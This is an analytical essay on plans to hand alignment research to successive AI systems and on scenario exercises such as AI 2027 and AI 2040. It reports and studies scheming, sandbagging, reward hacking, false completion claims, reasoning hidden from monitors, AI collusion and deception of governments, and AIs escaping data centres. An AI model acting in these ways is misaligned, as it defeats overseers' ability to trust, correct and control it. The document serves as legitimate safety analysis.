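*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by critics at Britain's AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), describes the procedure most clearly. Many copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

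In the early rounds, the agents write code, run experiments and search for misbehaviour, while people choose the questions and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents invent new research methods and write more of the safety assessments themselves. People then have about as much influence as a funder reviewing the work it paid for.

Carlsmith's main milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that reaching this milestone can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the milestone is achievable. Carlsmith also acknowledges that research at the level of top human experts may not be enough to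 align a superintelligence, no matter how much of it is done.

### What people need before they let go

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety group at Anthropic, set one of the highest standards. He wrote that developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved the core problems of alignment, or a problem almost as hard, before moving on from AI of roughly human ability to much stronger systems. One such alternative is *corrigibility*, which means that an AI reliably lets people correct it or switch it off. At the time, Anthropic still had its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate.

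A commenter on *The Checklist* thought a perfect solution was unlikely and proposed that developers build AI systems good enough to replace the best human experts, but preferably no smarter, then defer to them on hard questions. People would need to trust these systems' judgement and motives at least as much as those of well-regarded humans. Besides not scheming, the systems would have to reason well and make a real effort on questions where nobody could check the answer. The commenter wanted more than three years between reaching this point and having to build anything much smarter.

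The commenter's other condition was security. Once an AI system makes AI researchers more than five times as productive, its developers would have to protect it against the best-funded attacks a state can mount. Otherwise, a rival could steal the system and race ahead while the developers were still checking whether to trust it. *The Checklist* seemed to leave that level of protection until later.

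Joshua Clymer also aims for AI short of superintelligence in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He wants developers to focus on building AI that can safely replace human safety researchers, and to leave aligning much stronger systems to those replacements.

| Proposal | What people need | What the AI then does |
|---|---|---|
| *The Checklist* | A full solution to alignment or corrigibility | Most remaining safety research |
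| Commenter's alternative | Expert-level AI with trustworthy judgement, years of delay, very strong security | Advises on questions people can't check |
| *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* | AI that people can trust to replace safety researchers | Aligns its successors |
| Carlsmith | Ways to evaluate research, protection against scheming, enough time and resources | Expert-level research, still under human supervision if necessary |

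Carlsmith's version doesn't require a handoff at first. People could watch AI systems do research at full speed and step in only when they saw a problem. This keeps people from slowing the research down, but it works only if they notice the problem in time.

### The transfer of 2040

The deal in *AI 2040* pauses AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, which gives this strategy far more time than it would have at a company racing its competitors. Until people trust them, these expert-level systems stay in guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor them.

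According to 80,000 Hours, developers would next use better data, redesigned training and tools for inspecting a model's internals to make the systems honest and cooperative. They wouldn't yet have a guarantee that the systems are honest in every situation, but they would run vast numbers of them as alignment researchers and use the results to build AI that people can understand much better or even prove safe. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, imagines AI systems doing tens of billions of researcher-years of work. In his best case, they replace today's machine-learning systems with a more mathematical kind of AI.

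Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which is the final say over last-resort powers such as nuclear weapons. Elected or other human leaders keep the "policy layer", which covers ordinary decisions. If a leader tried to stage a coup or launch missiles for no reason, the AI would refuse. Alexander reasons that by then the greatest remaining dangers, including war and cheating on the deal, would come from people.

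An AI that refuses illegitimate orders must first recognise them. An order to launch for no reason is easy to recognise, but after a disputed election, two people might each claim to be president and accuse the other of a coup. People might also be unable to reverse the transfer of power, since an AI that can overrule a president could refuse to give the power back. In the scenario, countries, companies or individuals choose their AI systems' values, and the systems settle conflicts through bargaining too complex for people to follow. A country that disliked the result would have to trust its own AI's explanation of why it was fair.

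The plan treats superintelligence as a further step that needs an even higher standard of proof. A mistake could therefore be irreversible either at the 2040 transfer or when someone builds superintelligence.

### Why one step is still the first critical try

Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to dangerous ones, and that warning applies directly to this strategy. He expects some faults to appear only in more capable systems, and others to reappear there after developers think they have fixed them.

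The worst case is an AI that hides its goals until it can achieve them. It would pass the tests, do useful research and help its successor through the safety assessment, just as an aligned AI would. By the time its actions revealed the deception, it would be too late for anyone to use what they had learned.

Yudkowsky adds that if deception appears about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems, half of the problems first arise in systems that can already deceive. Researchers would then face the harder half with help from AI assistants they couldn't simply trust. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic warned that misaligned research models might sabotage safety work without people noticing. Anthropic thought researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know if they had.

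However small the increase in capability from one system to the next, developers still face a first critical try, because some system will be the first that could overpower humanity if it tried. Earlier systems never had that option, so their good behaviour doesn't show what this one will do.

### When small steps would help

Supporters reply that many small gaps in capability are easier to cross than one large gap. If Agent N+1 is only a little more capable than Agent N, Agent N may be able to do the extra research needed to align it. Whether smaller steps reduce the total risk depends on how the risk of each step changes with its size.

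Suppose that a single leap carries a 50% risk of a fatal mistake and that developers can divide it into ten equal steps with independent risks.

| How risk depends on the size of the step | Risk of each step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the size | 5% | 40% |
| In proportion to the square of the size | 0.5% | 5% |
| Almost all the risk is at one threshold | 50% at one step, nearly 0 at the others | 50% |

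The strategy works very well in the second row, where small changes rarely bring surprises. Yudkowsky's argument about deception corresponds to the third row. The risks may also not be independent. If Agent 3 is scheming undetected, it can help approve every later system, however small the remaining steps are.

Carlsmith thinks people could predict what an AI would do with a real chance to take over without first giving it one. He is confident that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher's knife, though he has never handed Bob one. Scientists also often predict cases they haven't observed. But the comparison with Bob makes his argument look stronger than it is, because other people much like Bob have held knives, while no AI has yet been able to take over the world. To be as confident about an AI, researchers would need to understand why it behaves well.

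Carlsmith replies more convincingly that an alignment MVP would be much weaker than a superintelligence and might have no realistic way to take over. People could then study it, correct it and use its research before they faced the critical try. He also says that training a system against a test for deception may teach it to hide. If developers keep the test out of training and use it as a final check, a pass is better evidence that the deception is gone.

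In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, one participant considered an AI that does six-month tasks safely but intends to betray people once they let it build its successor. The participant thought researchers might detect that intention, and that this would be easier than making a system behave well in conditions completely unlike its training. They suggested running a diverse group of AI researchers that could notice one another's faults. The group would help less if its members had been through the same training and shared a fault.

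For the strategy to succeed, at least five things would have to be true:

- The first system in the chain is not scheming, or people can get reliable work from it anyway.
- Abilities grow in small enough steps that no system is far beyond the one that assesses it.
- Systems show signs of deception while they are still bad at it.
- People and earlier systems can tell good safety research from bad.
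- Developers stop when an assessment goes badly, and have time to try something else.

The last condition depends on politics. A company with a lead of a few months can't repeat a long training run whenever it has doubts, but it might be able to under a ten-year agreement. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important even if automation succeeds, because rushing the research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous. So automated research can supplement the plans for buying time but is a poor substitute for them.

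The condition about scheming has a fallback, though Carlsmith finds it scary. People could use AI systems they suspect of scheming for work they can check thoroughly, such as experiments and mathematical proofs, until they learn enough to build systems they can trust. A scheming AI might still deliberately do mediocre work and withhold its best ideas. In this position, Carlsmith would first look for another plan, such as slowing down.

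### Convincing research that is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues think the strategy could fail even if none of the AI systems doing the research is scheming. They worry that honest systems, working with honest people, could produce a persuasive assessment that a misaligned AI is safe.

Much alignment research consists of tasks with no clear standard of success. Some tasks of this kind are still easy to check, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but on others people make systematic errors. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence. An 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually forced them to give up the idea. Alignment researchers can't count on a later experiment to correct them, because their mistake might be exposed by deploying a dangerous AI.

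They have to make two especially difficult judgements. Nobody can safely give an AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what happens, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and must judge how much these reveal. They must also judge how to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

For example, suppose people start with even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming, then read ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and reveal nothing. The probability of scheming is then

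0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%,

or about 5%, which is roughly fifty times higher. Every individual paper could report its results correctly, and the overall assessment would still be badly wrong.

Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to spot in AI research. Training a system to win reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes they notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people might not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Reviewers may also have to hurry through far more papers. Eventually, the arguments may rely on ideas that people cannot follow.

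Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks a large part of alignment research resembles ordinary science. Researchers can run quick experiments on AI models and look inside them, usually more easily than biologists can with living things. He is much less confident about what he calls conceptual research, such as working out new threats or overall strategies, where people can evaluate an idea only by thinking and arguing about it. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that effective altruists had spent ten years unable to decide whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right, although both were honest humans. Judging between AI systems that might be lying would be harder still.

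Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. In one experiment he proposes, physicists who don't know string theory would use an AI to try to reproduce recent results in the field that were missing from its training data. Getting the right answers would be evidence that people can use AI to evaluate research beyond their own expertise. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, in which experts supply the correct answers and non-experts do the checking.

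Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith about how far experiments can take the strategy. They point out that even a routine test involves many small judgements, such as which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it. Existing methods for dividing a difficult question into easier ones would leave some of these judgements in place, and they lack a good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual. So even if most of the work is ordinary science, the final decision to trust the next system still requires the kind of judgement he has least confidence in.

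Commercial incentives may help, because companies that want AI to do other kinds of science will also need ways to check its work. But a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that improving AI's abilities may be easier to automate than aligning it. Companies can measure ability through results such as revenue and try again after a failure, whereas they have to judge alignment through fallible human opinion and may not get a second attempt. If the commenter is right, each round of automation would widen the gap between what AI can do and what people know about its goals.

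### What AI researchers have shown so far

AI agents already do some alignment research. One problem they have worked on is *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which researchers train a strong model on the imperfect answers of a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising an AI cleverer than themselves. The usual measure is the share of the difference in performance that the strong model recovers:

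(score after training on the weak model's answers − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score).

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could score 90%, the difference is 30 points. A strong model that scores 80% after training on the weak model's answers has recovered two-thirds of it. Bowkis and colleagues report that agents now try to raise this fraction in research at Anthropic, while people still choose the measure. Tasks like this suit automation best because everyone can see whether the score has improved. This research is weaker evidence that agents could decide which scores matter for alignment. If agents begin to choose the measures too, a flaw in one could affect all the research that relies on it.

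Tests on impossible tasks are less encouraging. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default on coding tasks with no honest solution. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. These tests are extreme cases, and both companies have since released stronger models, so the figures do not measure how often current systems cheat in ordinary research. But alignment may include problems that nobody can solve in the time available, and an assistant that hides its failure to solve them would be especially harmful.

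People still catch many such faults easily, partly because models often state their intentions in the *chain of thought*, the written reasoning they produce before answering. That advantage may not last. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI tested penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning. As Carlsmith notes, the training hid the intention to cheat but didn't remove the cheating. Developers can avoid this mistake by reading the reasoning without training on it. But they would still lose the evidence if they moved to models whose reasoning people can't read, and competition might tempt them to do so. *AI 2040* assumes that its slowdown removes that temptation.

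This evidence supports using AI, under close supervision, for experiments that people can check. It comes from systems that people can still mostly understand, so it doesn't yet support a handoff.

### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, the people in charge have less reason to look after everyone else.

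Each transfer can look harmless. A company replaces its accountants because AI does the work better, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts contain fewer mistakes. Refusing would put either at a disadvantage, so they continue even if they dislike where it leads. The effects also reinforce one another. As people lose economic power, they may lose influence over the laws that could have protected it. This can happen without anyone building a treacherous AI or ordering a coup, and there may be no single moment when people recognise that they should stop.

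This is a serious problem for *AI 2040* because the plan would deliberately replace almost all human work. The 80,000 Hours summary of Kokotajlo's views includes the worry that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The scenario protects people with a payment tied to the amount of computing power. Alexander puts it at $25,000 a year per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steeply falling prices. The payment could make everyone rich, but people would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or their taxes.

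The division between sovereignty and policy offers less protection than it seems to. In the scenario, AI forecasters advise voters, politicians and journalists to help them make better decisions, and competing forecasters with good records might well do so. But if people can't follow the reasoning and nearly always accept the advice, AI would be making policy long before any formal transfer in 2040.

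Carlsmith recognises that relying on AI could weaken people's understanding and control even if each system behaves as intended, but he thinks the direct benefits for safety probably outweigh this. That is reasonable for alignment research, where refusing AI help could leave a much more dangerous problem unsolved. It answers Kulveit and colleagues less well, because they are concerned with society as a whole, where systems that serve their owners faithfully can still leave most people without power.

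Forethought has published an argument that handing decisions to AI systems could still be desirable. On some ethical views, the quality of decisions matters more than whether people vote on them, and if humans keep control, the future may be far worse than it could be. The argument includes a compromise in which people keep nearby resources and stay involved in the decisions they care about most, which would preserve much of ordinary self-government. But people would keep those resources only as long as the AI systems, or whoever directed them, respected the arrangement.

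## What happens when the plans are played out in scenarios?

A plan written as a list of measures can look sound because the list leaves out what rivals do in the meantime and how long each step takes. Some writers therefore test plans by turning them into stories with dated events. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* named this method in 2025. The writer tries to describe a plausible series of events in which a proposal makes the world better. The Project thinks many proposals for handling AGI fail this test, and that finding the weak step helps improve them.

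To write a scenario about a company that promises to use its lead for safety work, the writer has to name the month when the company learns that its AI is misaligned, the month when a competitor catches up, and the research result that arrives in between. If the writer can't think of a result that might come in time, the plan has a gap. Kokotajlo compares the exercise to preparing for a war. He told 80,000 Hours that if people succeed, it will probably be by muddling through, but that their chances depend on how many possibilities they have thought through beforehand.

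Stories are weak evidence about probability, because the author chooses the events and each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If a story has twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the one before, it has only a 12% chance of happening as written. A scenario can expose a missing step or show that a route to success is coherent, but it can't show how likely success is. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* starts from the view that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably, and recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures.

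Readers can at least check a dated scenario against later events. In July 2026, Kokotajlo said that events were going roughly as he and his colleagues had described in *AI 2027*, but that the break-in at Hugging Face was worse than any misbehaviour in the scenario for 2026, and that the US government was more willing to overrule the leading AI company than in the scenario. This record isn't yet enough to judge the plans, because the most important decisions come later in the scenario.

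### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leading company slows down. They diverge in October 2027, after OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has let an AI called Agent-4 take over most of its research. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, although the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind.

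OpenBrain shuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They ask isolated copies from different weeks the same questions, and the copies contradict each other because they can't coordinate their lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that has to reason in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts and would notice if it plotted against them.

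The slowdown uses up OpenBrain's lead, and by December DeepCent has an AI of similar ability. A merger saves the American project. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, about five times what DeepCent has. The other companies' leaders accept this in return for places in the merged project.

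Researchers then try many training methods on Safer-1 and read its reasoning to see which goals it learned. By January 2028 they have a method that produces an aligned system, Safer-2, which can follow the thinking of a more advanced successor even though people can't.

| System | Date | Speed of AI research | Can people follow its reasoning? | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 70 times normal | No | No |
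| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 times | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Above 20 times | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 times | Not fully | Researchers are satisfied |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Superintelligent | No | Researchers disagree |

In the slowdown ending, the step-by-step handoff happens very quickly. The first aligned system arrives about three months after the vote, and superintelligence arrives about six months after the vote. Yet Kokotajlo now argues that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment. AI labor would make up part of the missing time. If Safer-1 sped up alignment research as much as it speeds up AI research in general, three months would equal five years of human work. But Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment even in ten years. He and his co-authors acknowledge that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

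### What the good ending depends on

The story depends on luck in several places. Without the leaked memo, there might have been no vote, and if one of the six had changed sides, the committee would have been tied. Agent-4 has to be careless enough to get caught and weak enough to contain. The loss of speed from readable reasoning has to be small enough that the company can go back to it.

The most dangerous moment comes in April 2028, when the researchers have one chance to get Safer-4 right and AI systems have written most of the tests and safety arguments. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. This is what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, and it succeeds because the authors chose that outcome.

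*AI 2027* has two endings, and its authors wrote the catastrophic one first, without aiming for any particular result. A note to the scenario explains that the second was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. This suggests that the plan in the second ending would be hard to carry out. The authors do not recommend that plan, but they think many people, notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something like it.

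The ending also depends on OpenBrain being well ahead of its American competitors. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* instead gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind. A company in that position would lose its lead within weeks if it slowed down alone, perhaps before a president could arrange a merger. The real American companies were also close together in 2026, so this variant may be more realistic.

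### A bargain between two AIs

Human diplomacy fails in this ending. In December 2027 American and Chinese engineers believe that inspection could work, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the equipment to stop the other from cheating. Two months later the president chooses to race for a decisive victory. American cyberattacks slow China's AI research by 40%, and both countries start building robots and weapons.

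In July 2028 DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits that it is misaligned and offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts, reserving most of space for the Americans and their allies. To enforce the bargain, the two AIs design a third, Consensus-1, which will uphold it whatever anyone later orders. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and the two governments sign a treaty to replace their old chips with these. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but Chinese leaders believe they are signing an ordinary peace agreement. In 2030 the AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese government without bloodshed, and most countries join a world government under obvious American control.

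This looks very much like a pivotal act, because a powerful AI makes one deliberate move after which nobody can build a lethal rival. Like "burn all GPUs", the move targets the world's chips, though it replaces them over several months instead of melting them. The two AIs don't need to find every chip, because once most chips run the new system, anyone who wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war.

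The treaty resembles Critch's pivotal process in that two governments each install the new chips in their own territory. But two AIs designed the arrangement, and one government agreed to it because its own AI had lied about the terms. The treaty mainly serves to get the owners to hand over their chips without a fight.

The team did not set out to defend pivotal acts. They started with an unrestrained race, ruled out a deal between people, and ended up needing a superintelligence to make the world safe. This only weakly supports Yudkowsky's view of where such a race leads, because Larsen used to work at MIRI and the team knows the argument well. In the other ending, an AI also called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. Whether Consensus-1 saves or destroys humanity depends on whether at least one of the AIs that design it is aligned.

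Even the good ending leaves open who will rule. The Oversight Committee, by then five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials including the president, controls the AI. Members can read each other's conversations with the AI, so none can easily use it to plot against the rest. The scenario treats two outcomes as plausible: the committee gives up its power to Congress and the public, or it keeps that power permanently.

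### How Plans B, C and D end

*AI 2040* includes short stories for Plans B, C and D, which Kokotajlo summarised for 80,000 Hours. In each, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. The race then goes ahead, though Plan C delays it by at most a few months, and under Plan B the United States attacks Chinese AI. Under all three plans, people increasingly let AI systems improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more.

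If the United States, as the leader, is the only country whose promises go unchecked, China would have to trust the country it has most reason to fear. The authors chose to have the United States refuse inspection, so the stories aren't evidence that such talks would fail in reality. They do show how much depends on that decision, since an American government that accepted inspection could be on its way to Plan A.

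Kokotajlo describes a device that might make inspection easier to accept. Chinese auditors would bring a machine running Chinese AI systems to an American data centre, where it would search the company's internal records and report only whether anyone had broken the rules. The auditors would then delete the systems and destroy the machine so that no secrets could leave. American auditors would do the same in China. Nobody has built such a device yet, so inspectors would at first have to check instead that the chips were switched off.

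### The odds of Plan A

The authors give Plan A a 5–20% chance. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports slightly lower estimates from individual authors, ranging from 3% to 15%. According to Lawfare, which covers law and national security, Kokotajlo has since changed his own estimate. Under either range, the authors expect the world not to adopt the plan they recommend.

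Friedman also reports that the team gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6.3% a year if the risk is constant. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at 15%, so he must expect the world to survive most such failures. Even if every catastrophe followed a failed deal, no more than about 31% of failed deals could end in one.

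He thinks the plan is most likely to fail while the deal is still working, with regulators approving an AI that they wrongly believe is safe. He worries about this most in the first few years, before regulators and scientists have had much practice. OpenBrain risks essentially the same mistake with Safer-4, and Bowkis and colleagues fear it when AI systems do much of the safety research. Ten years of delay would give people longer to notice an error, but they would still have to judge whether an AI was safe.

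Kokotajlo's second worry is that the deal breaks down. Governments that dislike what they see in another country have to argue, bargain or threaten. A war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI could also end the inspections. He thinks the world would then be no worse off than without the deal, and perhaps better off, because scientists would have learned more about alignment. That depends heavily on someone destroying the extra chips, and Davidson doubts anyone would.

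A less ambitious plan might do as much good as Plan A if it were more likely to happen. The Project's illustrative estimates of the risk of an AI takeover are 75% at full speed and 40% with a careful domestic slowdown. If the 15% for Plan A is roughly comparable, Plan A removes 60 percentage points of risk and the domestic slowdown removes 35. The domestic slowdown would then be equally valuable if it were about 1.7 times as likely to happen, for example if it had a 17% chance and Plan A had a 10% chance. A gap of that size seems quite possible, because the United States could impose a domestic slowdown without China's agreement. The two plans can also follow one another.

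#### A story with a helpful government

Friedman mainly objects that a stress test can't simply assume the political change a policy depends on. Scott Alexander acknowledges this assumption in Astral Codex Ten, writing that America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that is in their interest. The scenario therefore tests whether Plan A could work with a wise American government, but readers learn little from it about how to get one.

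A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that it overlooked nationalization. If voters fear AI and distrust the companies, the reader argued, candidates will compete to offer the simplest remedy, which is for the government to take the companies over. The reader doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. The Project can hardly call this far-fetched, because the president in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, does roughly the same thing within weeks of the vote.

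Kokotajlo also concedes that readers can't easily tell the scenario's predictions from its recommendations. His rule is that everything except the main recommendations is a prediction, but some details are partly both. For example, foreigners in the story receive a smaller dividend from AI than Americans do. The authors expect politicians to be less generous abroad. They think a dividend with some foreign aid is a good idea, but they would prefer equal payments in the long run.

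Alexander defends the story as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, or to weaken safety rules in order to beat China, voters can ask where that would lead and whether that outcome would be at least as good as Plan A. This is a reasonable use of a scenario even if Plan A is unlikely.

### A hundred games

In a *tabletop exercise*, people play governments, companies and AI systems, and try to do what those actors would do. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such games. By July 2026 Kokotajlo's team had run about 100. Most begin a few months before AI research becomes fully automated and cover about a year in six or seven turns.

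When the scenarios are played as games, they usually end badly or in great danger. Countries and companies race, the president struggles with the companies for control, and the public is angry but achieves little. By the end, superintelligent systems could easily take over, because people have put them in charge of more and more to beat one another. Whether they do take over depends largely on the person playing the AI, who decides whether it is aligned. The games are therefore much better evidence of how people might behave under pressure than of the chance of an AI takeover.

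In one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they couldn't safely align their successors and advised a pause, but the players running the companies told the systems to go faster. In another, misaligned AI systems deliberately worked slowly because they didn't know how to make their successors loyal even to them.

Leaders often reverse course after an accident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late. In about four games, an AI escaped onto the internet, and most countries then shut down their data centres and began to rebuild slowly, much as in Plan A. When the players ran out of time, the AI was still moving between groups of laptops to avoid capture, and the United States, China or both were running secret projects with a few smuggled chips, so the players did not find out who would win.

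About ten games started with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, though not always:

- In about two games, governments limited compute without requiring companies to publish their research. Few people could study advanced AI, so after several years they had learned little about alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.
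- In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

That is about three disasters in ten games, twice the rate Kokotajlo expects for Plan A. But if the true risk were 15%, ten games would still produce three or more disasters about 18% of the time. He was also recalling the games in an interview and had forgotten some details. How the games failed is more useful than how many did. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If a president ended the pause after it had produced little safety research, the world would be almost as unprepared as before.

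### What other teams found

*Advanced AI possible futures* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, varies how fast AI improves and how concentrated control over it becomes. This produces five scenarios with two endings each. Some of the scenarios involve corporate dominance, rivalry between states or a sudden takeoff. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from GO-Science, the British government's science office, combines six major uncertainties into five narratives.

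| Exercise | Form | Role of policy |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One story, two endings | A forecast, not a recommendation |
| *AI 2040* | One long story, shorter alternatives | Recommends Plan A |
| AI Futures Project's games | About 100 games | Players choose |
| Centre for Future Generations | Five scenarios, ten endings | Readers test policies against them |
| GO-Science | Five narratives | Assumes no British intervention |

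A report that uses several scenarios depends less on one author's favourite story, but it still covers only a small part of what could happen. Even if each of GO-Science's six uncertainties had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations. GO-Science therefore expects the real future to mix elements of its five narratives.

The exercises agree most clearly that AI will be disruptive even if it develops slowly. The Centre for Future Generations considers futures without major disruption unlikely, and Kokotajlo thinks even today's AI would change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years. Both think AI could speed up its own development and want governments to hire many more people who understand it. The Centre for Future Generations adds that officials need faster ways to change their rules as AI improves. Governments could usefully do this before anyone knows which scenario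 is right.

Agreement between these teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because they talk to each other. The Centre for Future Generations consulted its own outside experts but also got informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Concentrated power appears in its scenarios partly because the Centre chose the concentration of power as one of the two things to vary.

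Some results about sabotage also recur. American cyberattacks in *AI 2027* slow Chinese research without stopping it, much as they do in Abecassis's war games. But these results come from a few games and a story, by people who share many assumptions about AI.

Much else comes from the AI Futures Project alone, including alignment within three months, the bargain between the two AIs, the American refusal of inspection and the better results of the games that start with Plan A. The British narratives could test the plans differently, because GO-Science left out its own government's policies so that officials could try out various responses. Officials might ask, for example, how Plan A would fare if AI improved slowly. The treaty would then forbid an intelligence explosion that nobody could yet start, and governments would have to fund inspections for years while the danger seemed remote.
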